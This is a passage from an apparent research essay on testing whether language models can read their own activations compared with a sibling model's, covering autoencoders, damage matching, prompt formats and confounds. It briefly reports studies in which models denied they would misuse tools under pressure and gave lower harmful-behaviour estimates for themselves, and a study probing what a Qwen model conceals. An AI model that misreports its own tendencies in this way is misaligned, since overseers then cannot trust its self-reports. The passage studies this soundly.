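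The result could be different for a language model. The activation for a hidden word is often a difference between two activations, and it may point in directions that are rare in activations from general text. A researcher should therefore repeat the random-completion test on the activations from the experiment. If the reader's answers change with each random completion, the map was fitted on too little data.

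Truong and Phan then looked for anything specific to a donor. They modelled the error for each pair as an overall mean plus a donor effect and a recipient effect, much like reader skill and source difficulty in the crossed design. This explained 75.5% of the variation between pairs. They could still identify the donor in all 20 pairs after subtracting what was common to each recipient. They needed the average scores for each digit to do this, since accuracy on each digit identified the donor only 25% of the time, no better than chance.

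They also found that the first version of their analysis computed the recipient's baseline partly from the data under test, which made some matches look nearly perfect. After they corrected this, all 20 identifications still held and the smallest margin fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, but a weaker effect might have disappeared. The p-value of 0.0083 is the lowest the test could produce with five networks.

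It's hard to say how large such donor-specific differences would be between language models, which have far more varied activations than networks trained on ten digits.

### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

Natural language autoencoders use reconstruction differently, to measure how closely an activation can be recovered after it is translated into English and back. This seems to offer a way to score a reader without knowing the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and applied it to several Claude models.

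The verbalizer describes the activation in up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the source model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the language model writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. After this, the system explained about 30% to 40% of the variance. They then trained the two together. The verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction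 error, while the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from these descriptions. This raised explained variance to between 60% and 80%. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style, so that it doesn't drift into text that only the reconstructor can decode.

A high score shows that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this doesn't make the description true. In its example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. The claim about softening bad news could then be false or missing without lowering the score.

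Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth helps reconstruction. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But this was only a noisy average, and the claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. False claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated false ones. This supports the objection, since a description seems to improve reconstruction by being near the right topic even when it is wrong. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved.

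Bazzani and Mossing found an even clearer gap between reconstruction and usefulness. As they continued to train their autoencoders, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period and the methods the model used to answer maths problems. They suggest that the descriptions may lose details that contribute little to reconstruction and gain others that contribute more. A verbalizer could also get a good reconstruction score by repeating the original text word for word.

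The score is even weaker evidence of self-access. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start from the source model's weights, so shared coordinates help the first to read the activation and the second to rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that their autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they haven't studied this carefully. This suggests that the autoencoders don't depend on special access to one model's states.

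Shared knowledge also complicates the comparison. In one test, the source had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The autoencoder's training text never mentioned the study, but the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named it. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the source, so it began with the source's knowledge of the study. A sibling without that knowledge might detect the same direction in the activation but be unable to name it, and it would then score lower even if its coordinates matched perfectly.

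To compare readers by reconstruction, a researcher would have to test every verbalizer on every source. For each source, the same reconstructor should be used for all verbalizers, and it should be trained beforehand on descriptions from a third model so that it isn't fitted to one verbalizer's style. Scores should be compared carefully across sources, because some activations are harder to reconstruct than others. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models throughout training, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they recovered known information.

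## Matching damage and format

Even accurately translated activations can disrupt the model that receives them. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether one language model could help another by passing it activations instead of text. The source was Pythia-160M, and the receiver was Pythia-410M, a larger model from the same family. Both processed the same passage and a question that required combining facts from it. The researchers took activations two thirds of the way through the source, translated them with a linear map, and inserted them token by token at the same relative depth in the receiver.

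The translated activations were close to the receiving model's own, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. But they never clearly improved the model's answers, and using them as a full replacement left almost no correct answers.

| What the receiving model got | Correct answers out of 396 (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 8.8 |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8 |
| Translated activations, added weakly | 9.3 |
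| Translated activations, blended in with a weight of 0.30 | 4.9 |
| Translated activations as replacements | 0.3 |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8 |
| Translated activations from a different question | 0.6 |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0 |
| Zeros | 0.3 |

The small gain from weak addition could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +1.3 points). The source was also the smaller model and had seen the same text, so it may have had nothing useful to add. The losses are more informative. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length recovered only half a point. After that correction, activations from the right question gave about three correct answers out of 396, and those from a wrong question gave about two.

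Full replacement inserts foreign activations and also removes the receiving model's own. Replacing them with zeros did about as much harm, so the study can't show whether the harm came from disruption by the foreign activations or from the loss of information. The two are easier to separate in an activation reader, because the activation is usually inserted at a placeholder that held nothing the reader needed. If the reader then gets worse at ordinary tasks, the inserted vector has disrupted it.

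Suppose reader B receives A's activation for "bread". The vector may carry the word in a form that B can use, but it may also shift B's activations along directions that B uses for something else, such as which language to write in. B might then misinterpret the question or start an answer that becomes incoherent. B would get no credit for that item, although it had the same information as reader A.

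### Measuring damage on neutral text

To measure damage, a researcher can insert the activation at a placeholder, follow it with unrelated text, such as an encyclopedia article about rivers, and record how the reader's next-token predictions change. Let $p_t(w)$ be the probability that the reader gives to token $w$ at position $t$ with nothing inserted, and $q_t(w)$ the probability with vector $v$ inserted. The average KL divergence over $T$ positions is

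$$D(v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\,\log\frac{p_t(w)}{q_t(w)}.$$

It equals 0 if the insertion changes nothing. If the reader chose between only two tokens, and the insertion moved their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 50% each, the divergence at that position would be 0.19.

An alternative is perplexity, which depends only on the probability that the reader gives to the tokens that actually come next:

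$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t(x_t)\Big)$$

A rise in perplexity from 12 to 15 means roughly that the reader is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens instead of 12. KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, while perplexity changes only if the reader gets better or worse at predicting real text.

Neither measure should use the prompt that asks about the activation. The activation is supposed to change the reader's output on that prompt, so a reader that reads it well would look badly damaged. Even on neutral text, the content of an activation for "bread" may make "flour" slightly more likely. Using text about unrelated subjects keeps this effect small.

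It also helps to ask the reader a few questions that it can answer without the activation, such as what the capital of France is, while the activation is in place. If its accuracy on these questions falls from 98% to 80%, the disruption probably affects its answers about the activation too.

### Equal length does not mean equal damage

Rescaling all activations to a common length, as Karvonen and colleagues do, doesn't make them equally damaging. In the Pythia experiment, the receiving model's own activations did no harm at normal length, while translated and random vectors of the same length ruined almost every answer.

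That comparison is biased in favor of a model's own activations, because putting an activation back exactly where it came from changes nothing. A reader normally receives its own activation in a different place, such as a layer-20 activation at layer 1, and this can disrupt the reader too. An experimenter therefore has to measure the damage from a model's own activations rather than assume it is zero.

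The reason that length isn't enough is that the later layers respond much more to some directions than to others. For a short vector with direction $u$ and length $s$, the damage is approximately

$$D(su) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,u^\top F u,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the reader's predictions are to a push in each direction. Take a toy reader with two numbers per activation and

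$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.005 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A vector of length 1 causes damage of 0.04 along the first axis and 0.0025 along the second, a sixteenfold difference. A vector along the second axis would have to be four times as long to cause the same damage as one along the first. The approximation fails for long vectors, so the researcher has to measure damage at each scale.

### Choosing scales that do equal harm

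The calibration for one reader takes five steps:

1. Collect a sample of the reader's own activations, a sample of the sibling's activations, and some random vectors.
2. Rescale them all to a common length, then insert them into neutral text at several multiples of that length and measure the average damage.
3. Choose a target level of damage at which the reader can still answer ordinary questions.
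4. For each kind of vector, find the scale that reaches the target.
5. Check the match on new vectors and new text before asking the reader anything about the activations.

Suppose the measurements for reader A come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Scale | Damage from own activations | Damage from sibling's activations | Damage from random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
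| 2 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.320 | 0.080 |

If the target damage is 0.08, the researcher would insert the sibling's activations at scale 2, random vectors at scale 4 and A's own activations at about 2.8. The random vectors contain no answer, so the reader's score with them is the baseline for how well it guesses when equally disrupted.

This removes the difference in damage, but A's own activations are now 1.4 times as long as the sibling's, which may make their content easier to read. One solution is to repeat the comparison at several levels of damage and see whether A's own activations keep their lead. Another is to leave both kinds of activation at scale 2 and add a random vector to each of A's own. A random vector at scale 2.8 does about 0.04 damage by itself, which would bring the total to roughly 0.08 without strengthening the content. The damage from two vectors together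 doesn't always equal the sum of their separate damage, so the researcher should measure the combination.

Averages can also hide a mismatch. An average of 0.08 could mean that every vector does damage of 0.08, or that nine in ten do 0.01 and the tenth does 0.71. In the second case, the reader would fail on about a tenth of the items because of disruption and process the rest almost normally. It's better to match the whole distribution, or to pair own and sibling activations that do similar damage.

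Each reader needs its own calibration, because damage depends on the weights that receive the vector. Trained readers should be trained on a range of scales. Training can also teach a reader to tolerate the activations it sees most often. If reader A has trained only on its own activations, those activations may do less damage for that reason alone.

### A study that tried to match damage

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this kind of matching to test whether models can detect that someone has altered their processing. The study combines more controls than most work on self-report, though it doesn't compare siblings. Ferrara altered a component of a model, such as its residual stream at layer 16, while the model processed a question from a standard benchmark, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. The main results cover eight open models with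 0.5 to 15 billion parameters.

Ferrara compared the altered runs with three controls:

- In a sham run, the model gets the same item and the same question, but nothing has changed. A model that always reports a change therefore scores no better than chance.
- In a random-perturbation run, a random direction replaces the intended intervention, at a strength meant to disturb the model's output equally. This tests whether the model notices the particular change or only that something is wrong.
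- A text-only observer is an unaltered copy of the model that has only the visible text to go on. In the main test, the question comes before the model has written anything, so the observer sees only the task.

To match the disturbance, Ferrara used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

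Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on which distribution comes first, and it can't exceed about 0.69.

The main score is the probability that the model reports a change more strongly in an altered run than in a sham run, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the score was 0.5007, and a statistical test put any advantage over guessing below 0.0015. The smaller test of all eight models also found no ability to detect the changes. A further test on three models varied the layer and included changes to attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features, and it found no such ability either.

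Two checks make this null result more convincing. In the first, Ferrara trained probes on layer 16 activations to tell altered runs from sham runs. The probes were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, and probes on later layers made no errors on the 48 test examples. Both models' activations therefore contained evidence of a change.

For the other check, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report alterations and tested it on 100 directions it had not seen in training. The copy correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the questions and scoring can detect a real ability. It had learned to report one kind of change, in which random directions replaced the activations of the first three tokens. Other kinds might be harder to report.

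The damage was closely matched only for Qwen, where the random perturbation changed the output almost exactly as much as the real intervention (0.231 against 0.234). For Mistral, the random perturbation changed the output about 40% more (0.080 against 0.057). The other six models received random vectors of length 1, which were not matched for damage.

This weakens one of the study's secondary findings. Several models reported a change more often after the random perturbation than after the intended one. The rates were 38% and 7% for GLM-4-9B, and 58% and 30% for Phi-4. Ferrara concludes that the reports respond to disturbance in general. But these two models had no matched control, so we don't know which perturbation disturbed them more. Ferrara also argues, without reporting a measurement, that random directions usually do less damage at equal length. If so, these models reported the milder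 disturbance more often.

The comparison with the observers has a similar problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-4 reported changes more often than their observers did, but neither could tell altered runs from sham runs, so they may just have been more likely to answer yes in general. The observers were also questioned in the third person, so the two conditions differed in wording as well as access.

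Damage also affected which answers Ferrara could score. In the test on three models, 11.1% of answers were unusable in sham runs and 14.4% in altered runs. The main analysis dropped these answers along with their paired runs. Counting the unusable answers as reports of no change instead moved the pooled result for Qwen and Mistral from almost exactly chance ($d'$ = 0.004, where zero is chance) to clearly below it ($d'$ = −0.122).

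The same choice arises when comparing readers. Suppose a sibling's activations make a reader give garbled answers more often. Dropping those answers would remove the cases with the worst damage, but marking them wrong would count disruption as a failure to read. An experimenter should report the score both ways, along with the share of unusable answers for every pair.

### What has to be identical

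In Ferrara's experiment, every usable yes-or-no answer from Qwen was that nothing had changed, so these answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs no better than chance. But Qwen's average stated confidence was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered runs, and confidence distinguished the two with a score of 0.647. If one reader had answered yes or no and another had rated its confidence, the second would have scored higher even if both were the same model.

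| Setting | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Layer | The depth at which the activation comes out and the depth at which it goes in |
| Position | The token that supplies the activation and the placeholder that receives it |
| Number of vectors | How many vectors represent one item |
| Scale and normalization | The length of each vector relative to the reader's own activations, and whether the average has been subtracted |
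| Method of insertion | Adding to the existing activation or replacing it |
| Prompt template | The wording, the chat markers, and what the prompt says about the source |
| Answer options | Open answer or list, the number of choices, and their order |
| Length limit | Enough room for every model to finish its answer |

The same setting can affect two models differently. Layer 8 is two thirds of the way through Pythia-160M but one third of the way through Pythia-410M, so Zhang and Xin matched layers by relative depth. Ferrara allowed most models 128 tokens per answer, and Qwen3-14B used them up on preliminary reasoning. Only 5 of its 384 answers were usable, so Ferrara excluded it. If a sibling comparison had included that model, its low score would have come from the length limit.

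### How much a scale and a bias can change

Scale matters especially for SelfIE, which asks an untrained reader a question such as "What is the meaning of X?" with an activation in place of X. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Kharlapenko and colleagues, who found that different vectors need different scales and that most vectors work only within a narrow range. Outside that range, the model still writes fluent descriptions, but they are unrelated to the vector.

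Pepper and colleagues give an example, which they acknowledge they selected, of a feature that responds to code defining what a program does when an event occurs. Untrained SelfIE described the feature as a small hill at scale 1, a device that detects events at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. The researchers then had a model write texts to match each description, and found that 0%, 17% and 3% of the texts, respectively, activated the feature. An experimenter who used scale 2 for one model and scale 3 for another could easily mistake the effect of scale for a difference in the models' ability.

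To make the method more reliable, Pepper and colleagues trained small adapters that transform the activation before the model receives it, while leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest useful adapter is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector, called the bias, that stays the same for every activation. The table compares adapters for features from a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The loss measures how unlikely the model finds the correct description of a feature it hasn't trained on, so lower is better.

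| Adapter | Trained numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Scale, bias and a limited matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Unrestricted matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

The bias $b$ accounts for about 85% of the improvement achieved by the best adapter. Since $b$ never varies, it can't contain information about any particular activation. It seems mainly to determine what sort of answer the model writes. When the adapter was given a vector of zeros, the model produced a generic description like those in the training data. When the training descriptions were in capital letters, the model answered in capitals.

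Some of the lower loss therefore reflects only a better match in style, but the answers also became much more accurate. In another test, the activations represented encyclopedia topics, and the researchers kept the best of six descriptions for each. Untrained SelfIE identified the right topic 1.3% of the time, compared with 79.4% for an adapter with only a scale and a bias. The model's weights and the activations were the same in both cases, so the activations must already have contained enough information to identify most topics, and the untrained format had kept it out of the model's descriptions.

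If an experimenter tuned an adapter for A's activations but used untrained SelfIE for B's, A could appear to have a large self-reading advantage. Using one adapter for both wouldn't necessarily be fair either, because adapters don't always work on kinds of vector they weren't trained on. A scale-and-bias adapter trained on dictionary features identified only 8.7% of the encyclopedia topics. Each pair of reader and source should therefore get the same type of adapter, trained on the same kind of material.

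These adapters do have an important advantage for comparisons with siblings. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so a model that reads itself is not a retrained copy. Keeping the weights fixed reduces accuracy little, if at all. On the encyclopedia topics, an adapter with an unrestricted matrix scored 82.9%, and readers that Pepper and colleagues trained with LoRA scored 81.6%.

### Wording and answer options

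The wording of a question can matter even when nobody inserts an activation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models received a description of a situation and estimated how often they would act in a certain way, such as giving up a correct answer when a user disagreed. On average, these estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' measured behaviour. When the researchers described two situations and asked in which one the model was more likely to act that way, the average correlation was 0.22. The researchers didn't use paired questions on one of the nine evaluations, but leaving that evaluation out of both averages makes little difference.

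The gap was clear on a test of misuse under pressure. When asked directly, models tended to deny they would ever misbehave, so their estimates couldn't rank the situations. Paired questions, which don't require a model to admit to any particular rate, gave a correlation of 0.21. A reader might similarly refuse to describe an activation about a harmful subject but correctly pick the subject from a list. If only one of two siblings has had safety training, an open question could make the one without it look like the better reader.

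On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models also gave estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. When models saw the exact test questions, their estimates for AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour about as well as their estimates for themselves (correlations of 0.28 and 0.24). The researchers got the same result when they also removed mention of the model from the description before the question.

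Using "this is your own activation" for one source and "this is another model's activation" for the other changes the prompt's wording along with the source. The simplest solution is to use one neutral description for both. To test whether the label matters, an experimenter can pair each source with each label, so that reader A sometimes receives B's activation labeled as A's own. If A has an advantage on activations labeled as its own, regardless of their source, that advantage is an effect of wording.

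Models may favour an option because of its place in a list, so *Strangers to Themselves* swapped the order of the two choices in half the runs. A list can also hide damage, because a badly disrupted reader may still answer with a letter when it couldn't write a sensible description. Using both open and closed questions for every pair would reveal this.

### One shared format or the best for each pair

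An experimenter can reasonably use the same format for every pair or find the best format for each. Using the same scale, prompt and answer options throughout is simple and prevents the experimenter from favouring one pair. But if the experimenter developed that format while testing a model on itself, it may suit the model's own activations best. Finding the best format for each pair compares how well each reader can do under good conditions.

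The choice can reverse the result. Suppose reader A gets the following scores out of 100 at three scales.

| Scale | Own activations | Sibling's activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 38 |
| 2 | 66 | 48 |
| 4 | 54 | 61 |

With a shared scale of 2, A reads its own activations 18 points better than the sibling's. With a shared scale of 4, it reads them 7 points worse. When each source gets its best scale, A reads its own 5 points better. The comparison at the best scales is a fairer test of self-access, because results at an unsuitable scale don't show what the reader can extract from the activations. The comparison at a shared scale is more relevant to someone who wants to use an existing reader on a new model without retuning it.

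Choosing the best-scoring format also risks choosing a lucky result. If six formats are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.8 points too high on average. A pair tested with six formats would then seem better than an equally good pair tested with one. In their tests on dictionary features, Pepper and colleagues gave every method six candidate descriptions, chose the best using one set of random samples, and scored it again on a new set. Someone comparing siblings should likewise give each pair the same number of attempts, choose the format on one set of items, and report the score on another.

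*Strangers to Themselves* compromised by choosing one setting for each method and evaluation, using results averaged over six smaller models, and applying it unchanged to every model on new data. The researchers found that tuning the settings separately for the larger models would have added little. A sibling study could do the same, as long as the models used to choose the format include neither sibling or include both with equal weight.

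Matching damage complicates this choice, because the scale that gives the best score may not give equal damage. The experimenter can calculate the own-pair excess under the shared format, under the best format for each pair, and at equal damage with the other settings tuned. An excess that appears only under the shared format probably comes from that format. If the excess remains after tuning but disappears at equal damage, unequal damage is the likelier cause, unless the new scales have also weakened the content of one source's activations.

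## Ruling out answers that do not need the activations

Even with damage and format matched, a reader can score well without finding the answer in its source's activation. Suppose source A has processed "My name is Maria Silva", and the reader must say which country A associates with her. The reader might recover the name from the activation and guess Brazil. It might have learned the answer by training on the same biographies as A. Or it might choose the most common answer in the test. In each case, a correct answer is not evidence that A's activation contained Maria's country.

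Each of these routes can make a self-reading advantage look larger or smaller than it is.

| Route to the answer | Inflates the advantage when | Hides the advantage when |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the input text | The source's own reader recovers the text better | Both readers recover it equally well |
| Shared knowledge | A reader shares facts with its own source but not with the sibling | All the models know the same facts |
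| Guessing from regularities | A reader has learned how often its own source gives each answer | Both readers make the same good guesses |

Questions that can be answered without the activations can hide much of the difference between two readers. Suppose reader A can read 60% of activations correctly and reader B can read 40%, but both can answer 80% of the questions without reading anything. They will score 92% and 88%, so a 20-point difference in reading ability shrinks to 4 points.

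The crossed design doesn't remove the inflating effects, which end up in the own-pair excess just as compatibility does.

### Success from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) checks whether common tests of activation readers require activations. In these tests, the source processes a short text that mentions, for example, a country, and the reader has to name that country's currency. In others, the reader has to name the company that makes a product or the sport an athlete plays.

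The experiment tested two methods, using the same model as reader and source. Patchscopes inserts one activation into the reader without further training, at each layer in turn. An item counts as correct if any of the resulting answers contains the right word. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the reader and gives it the activations of every token in the text. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model received the text and the question, but no inserted activations. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks.

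| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The LIT reader was not given the text, so it had to get the country the question was about from the activations. It could then supply the currency from general knowledge. LIT therefore used the activations even though it tied with the text-only model for Llama.

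The same tasks, which need no privileged information, also produced a large self-reading advantage. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT's average accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.61 when Llama read activations from the same layer. Ministral scored 0.68 when it had the text, so it knew most of the answers, and its main problem was evidently getting the subject of the question out of Llama's activations. Millicent Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have trained the cross-model readers well enough.

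### Rebuilding the text from activations

Millicent Li and colleagues tested how much of the text the activations preserve by training separate models to reconstruct the text from layer 15 of Llama. Reconstructions from the activations of all tokens were nearly word for word and scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The best score from a single activation was 13. Reconstructions from one activation often kept the general shape of a phrase but changed the details. For example, a team that moved into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became a team that moved to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

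They then gave these reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the original questions. With text rebuilt from all the activations, its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as LIT's. With text rebuilt from one activation, its average accuracy was about 0.31, not far below the 0.38 for Patchscopes, which had 32 attempts at every question.

Giving the reader one vector instead of many limits how much of the input text it can recover, but doesn't prevent recovery. In the invented experiment with siblings A and B, the hidden word appears in the prompt, so a reader that names it has recovered input text. The experiment can therefore measure how well a reader recovers words, but it can't show that the reader can identify how the source was processing them.

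*Activation Oracles* trained its readers largely on predicting text near an activation, so they may be especially likely to answer this way. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on new tasks. One task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained.

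The researchers also edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, while keeping the words at the position of the activations the same. When the oracle correctly changed its answer, it was mostly repeating a keyword from the text just before that position.

The oracles performed at or near chance on three tasks where nearby text couldn't help. One task used logic and maths problems that were missing some information. The researchers took identical phrases from the model's reasoning about complete and incomplete versions of a problem, and the oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of 54 cases.

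In tasks closer to their training, the oracles did extract information that was not in the text. They detected that researchers had steered a model towards talking like a pirate before the change showed in its writing. They also did better than a text-only model at choosing among four reasons for a change of mind (66% against 47%), though on only 15 questions.

### When the reader and source know different things

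If both models have learned the same facts, a text-only test can't show whether an answer reflects the reader's knowledge or the source's. Millicent Li and colleagues therefore invented 72 people, each with a country and five favourite things, such as a food and a sport. They fine-tuned the source on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but did not train the reader on this material. The source then processed only "My name is" followed by a name, and the reader had to supply that person's details.

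The data came in three versions. In the plausible version, the details suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the details at random. In the fantasy version, they made up both the names and the details, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria. The table shows how often each method named the right country, with Llama-3.1-8B as both source and reader.

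| What the source had learned | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible details | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled details | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fantasy details | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the details are plausible, LIT seems to read the source model twice as well as a text-only model given only the name. Part of this lead comes from the scoring, which counted only the first 20 tokens and so penalised the text-only model's longer answers. In the more revealing test, where the details were shuffled, LIT named the country that suited the person's name 94% of the time and the country the source model had learned 3% of the time.

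The reader did not necessarily ignore the right answer. The source could recall between 50% and 92% of the fantasy details when prompted for them, depending on the type of detail, but it may not retrieve someone's favourite food while processing only their name. In a follow-up with 200 fantasy people and at most ten possible answers per question, a classifier trained on the source's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The details were probably hard to decode, so the reader relied on its own assumptions instead.

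The follow-up also trained the reader on fantasy biographies. With LIT, the reader then scored 24% on average when reading a source that had learned the same fantasy world, and 27% when reading the original Llama, which had learned nothing about these people. If the reader's answers had come from what the source had learned, it should have done no better than guessing on the original Llama. None of the 27% can come from what the source had learned, though guessing among ten options could explain some of it.

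A reader copied from A can answer questions about A's facts even if the activation contains only a name, which is a serious problem for comparisons between fine-tuned siblings. But readers don't always depend on what they already know, since Karvonen and colleagues found that their readers could recover some biographical facts that were absent from both the input and the readers' training.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* gives a more natural example. Qwen models avoid discussing some subjects they have information about, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The researchers asked an oracle built from Qwen what the source model was concealing. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the conversation did about as well on most prompts. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations, perhaps because its training had weakened Qwen's tendency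 to avoid these subjects.

### Labels that the words already predict

Regularities in a task can also make a model seem to read its own activations. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which models processed sentences about everyday actions, some of them morally wrong. The experimenters chose a direction in the model's activations and split the sentences into two groups by how far each sentence's activation lay along it. They then gave the model labeled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Success seemed to show that the model could detect its own internal states.

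One direction was the first principal component, along which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each sentence's average word embedding. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model could therefore have succeeded by learning which kinds of sentence got which label.

Singh and colleagues took another direction from a probe meant to separate moral from immoral actions, which they trained after randomly reassigning the moral labels. The direction no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, but it still defined a precise property of the model's activations, which a model with access to them could in principle predict perfectly. Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama were similar.

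The drop shows that the original success depended on meaning, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no access to its activations. An arbitrary direction may have little effect on what the model does, and a few hundred examples may not be enough for the model to learn it.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study of conflicting beliefs, where a prompt might assert that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict how strongly their internal states favoured the false answer or the true one. A classifier that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" predicted the labels for the true answer with 50% accuracy for Llama-3-70B and 57% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models. The two names alone therefore carry as much information about the labels as the models demonstrated, though the accuracies aren't a fair comparison of skill because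 the classifiers trained on far more examples than the 30 in each model's prompt.

Siblings process the same words, so labels like these would usually hide a difference between them. A classifier trained on the input embeddings shows how high a score is possible from the words alone. If both readers score near that level, the experimenter needs to ask about a different property.

### Looking only at disagreements

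Models of similar ability tend to get the same questions right, which also makes their internal states hard to tell apart. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, some from that model's own activations and others from a different model's activations on the same question. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with an embedding model as an additional external model.

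Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows the range of the own-model probe's lead over the best outside probe, across three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Questions in the test | Facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.012 to +0.021 | −0.025 to 0.000 |
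| Only those where the two models' results differ | +0.015 to +0.034 | −0.060 to +0.012 |

When all questions were included, Gemma was the only model whose own activations consistently predicted its correctness on factual questions better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations were usually also the best for predicting the other models' correctness, so Gemma may just represent questions more informatively. But any two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of the factual questions. A probe trained on one model's activations could therefore predict another model's correctness well by detecting whether the first model would succeed.

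When Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on disagreements, the own-model probe had a statistically significant lead in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. It had no reliable lead in mathematics. A plausible explanation is that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. The lead on facts was also near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, where models retrieve facts.

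These leads are small. The published figures imply that, averaged over layers, the own-model probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on factual disagreements. A probe's success suggests that A's activations contain information about A that B's activations lack, even when both models process the same question, but it doesn't show that a model can report its own state.

### Why disagreements tell us most, and how they can mislead

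Suppose siblings A and B would give the same answer to 90 out of 100 questions. Reader A is asked to report what each source would answer, but it ignores the activations and always gives its own answer. It scores 100 on A's activations and 90 on B's. If reader B does the same, the own-pair excess is 10 points, even though neither reader used the activations.

On the ten disagreements, reader A scores 10 out of 10 when the source is A and 0 out of 10 when it is B. A reader that uses the activations would get most of them right for both sources. The two strategies give identical answers on the other 90 questions, so they don't show which one the reader is using.

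Restricting the test to disagreements therefore increases a false advantage as well as a real one. The most informative result is whether reader A switches to B's answer when given B's activation. Millicent Li and colleagues propose a test of this kind, using questions that the reader and source answer differently.

Selecting disagreements also has risks:

- Disagreements are often borderline questions, on which a slightly different prompt might reverse either model's answer. The experimenter should choose the items from one set of runs and confirm the disagreement in another.
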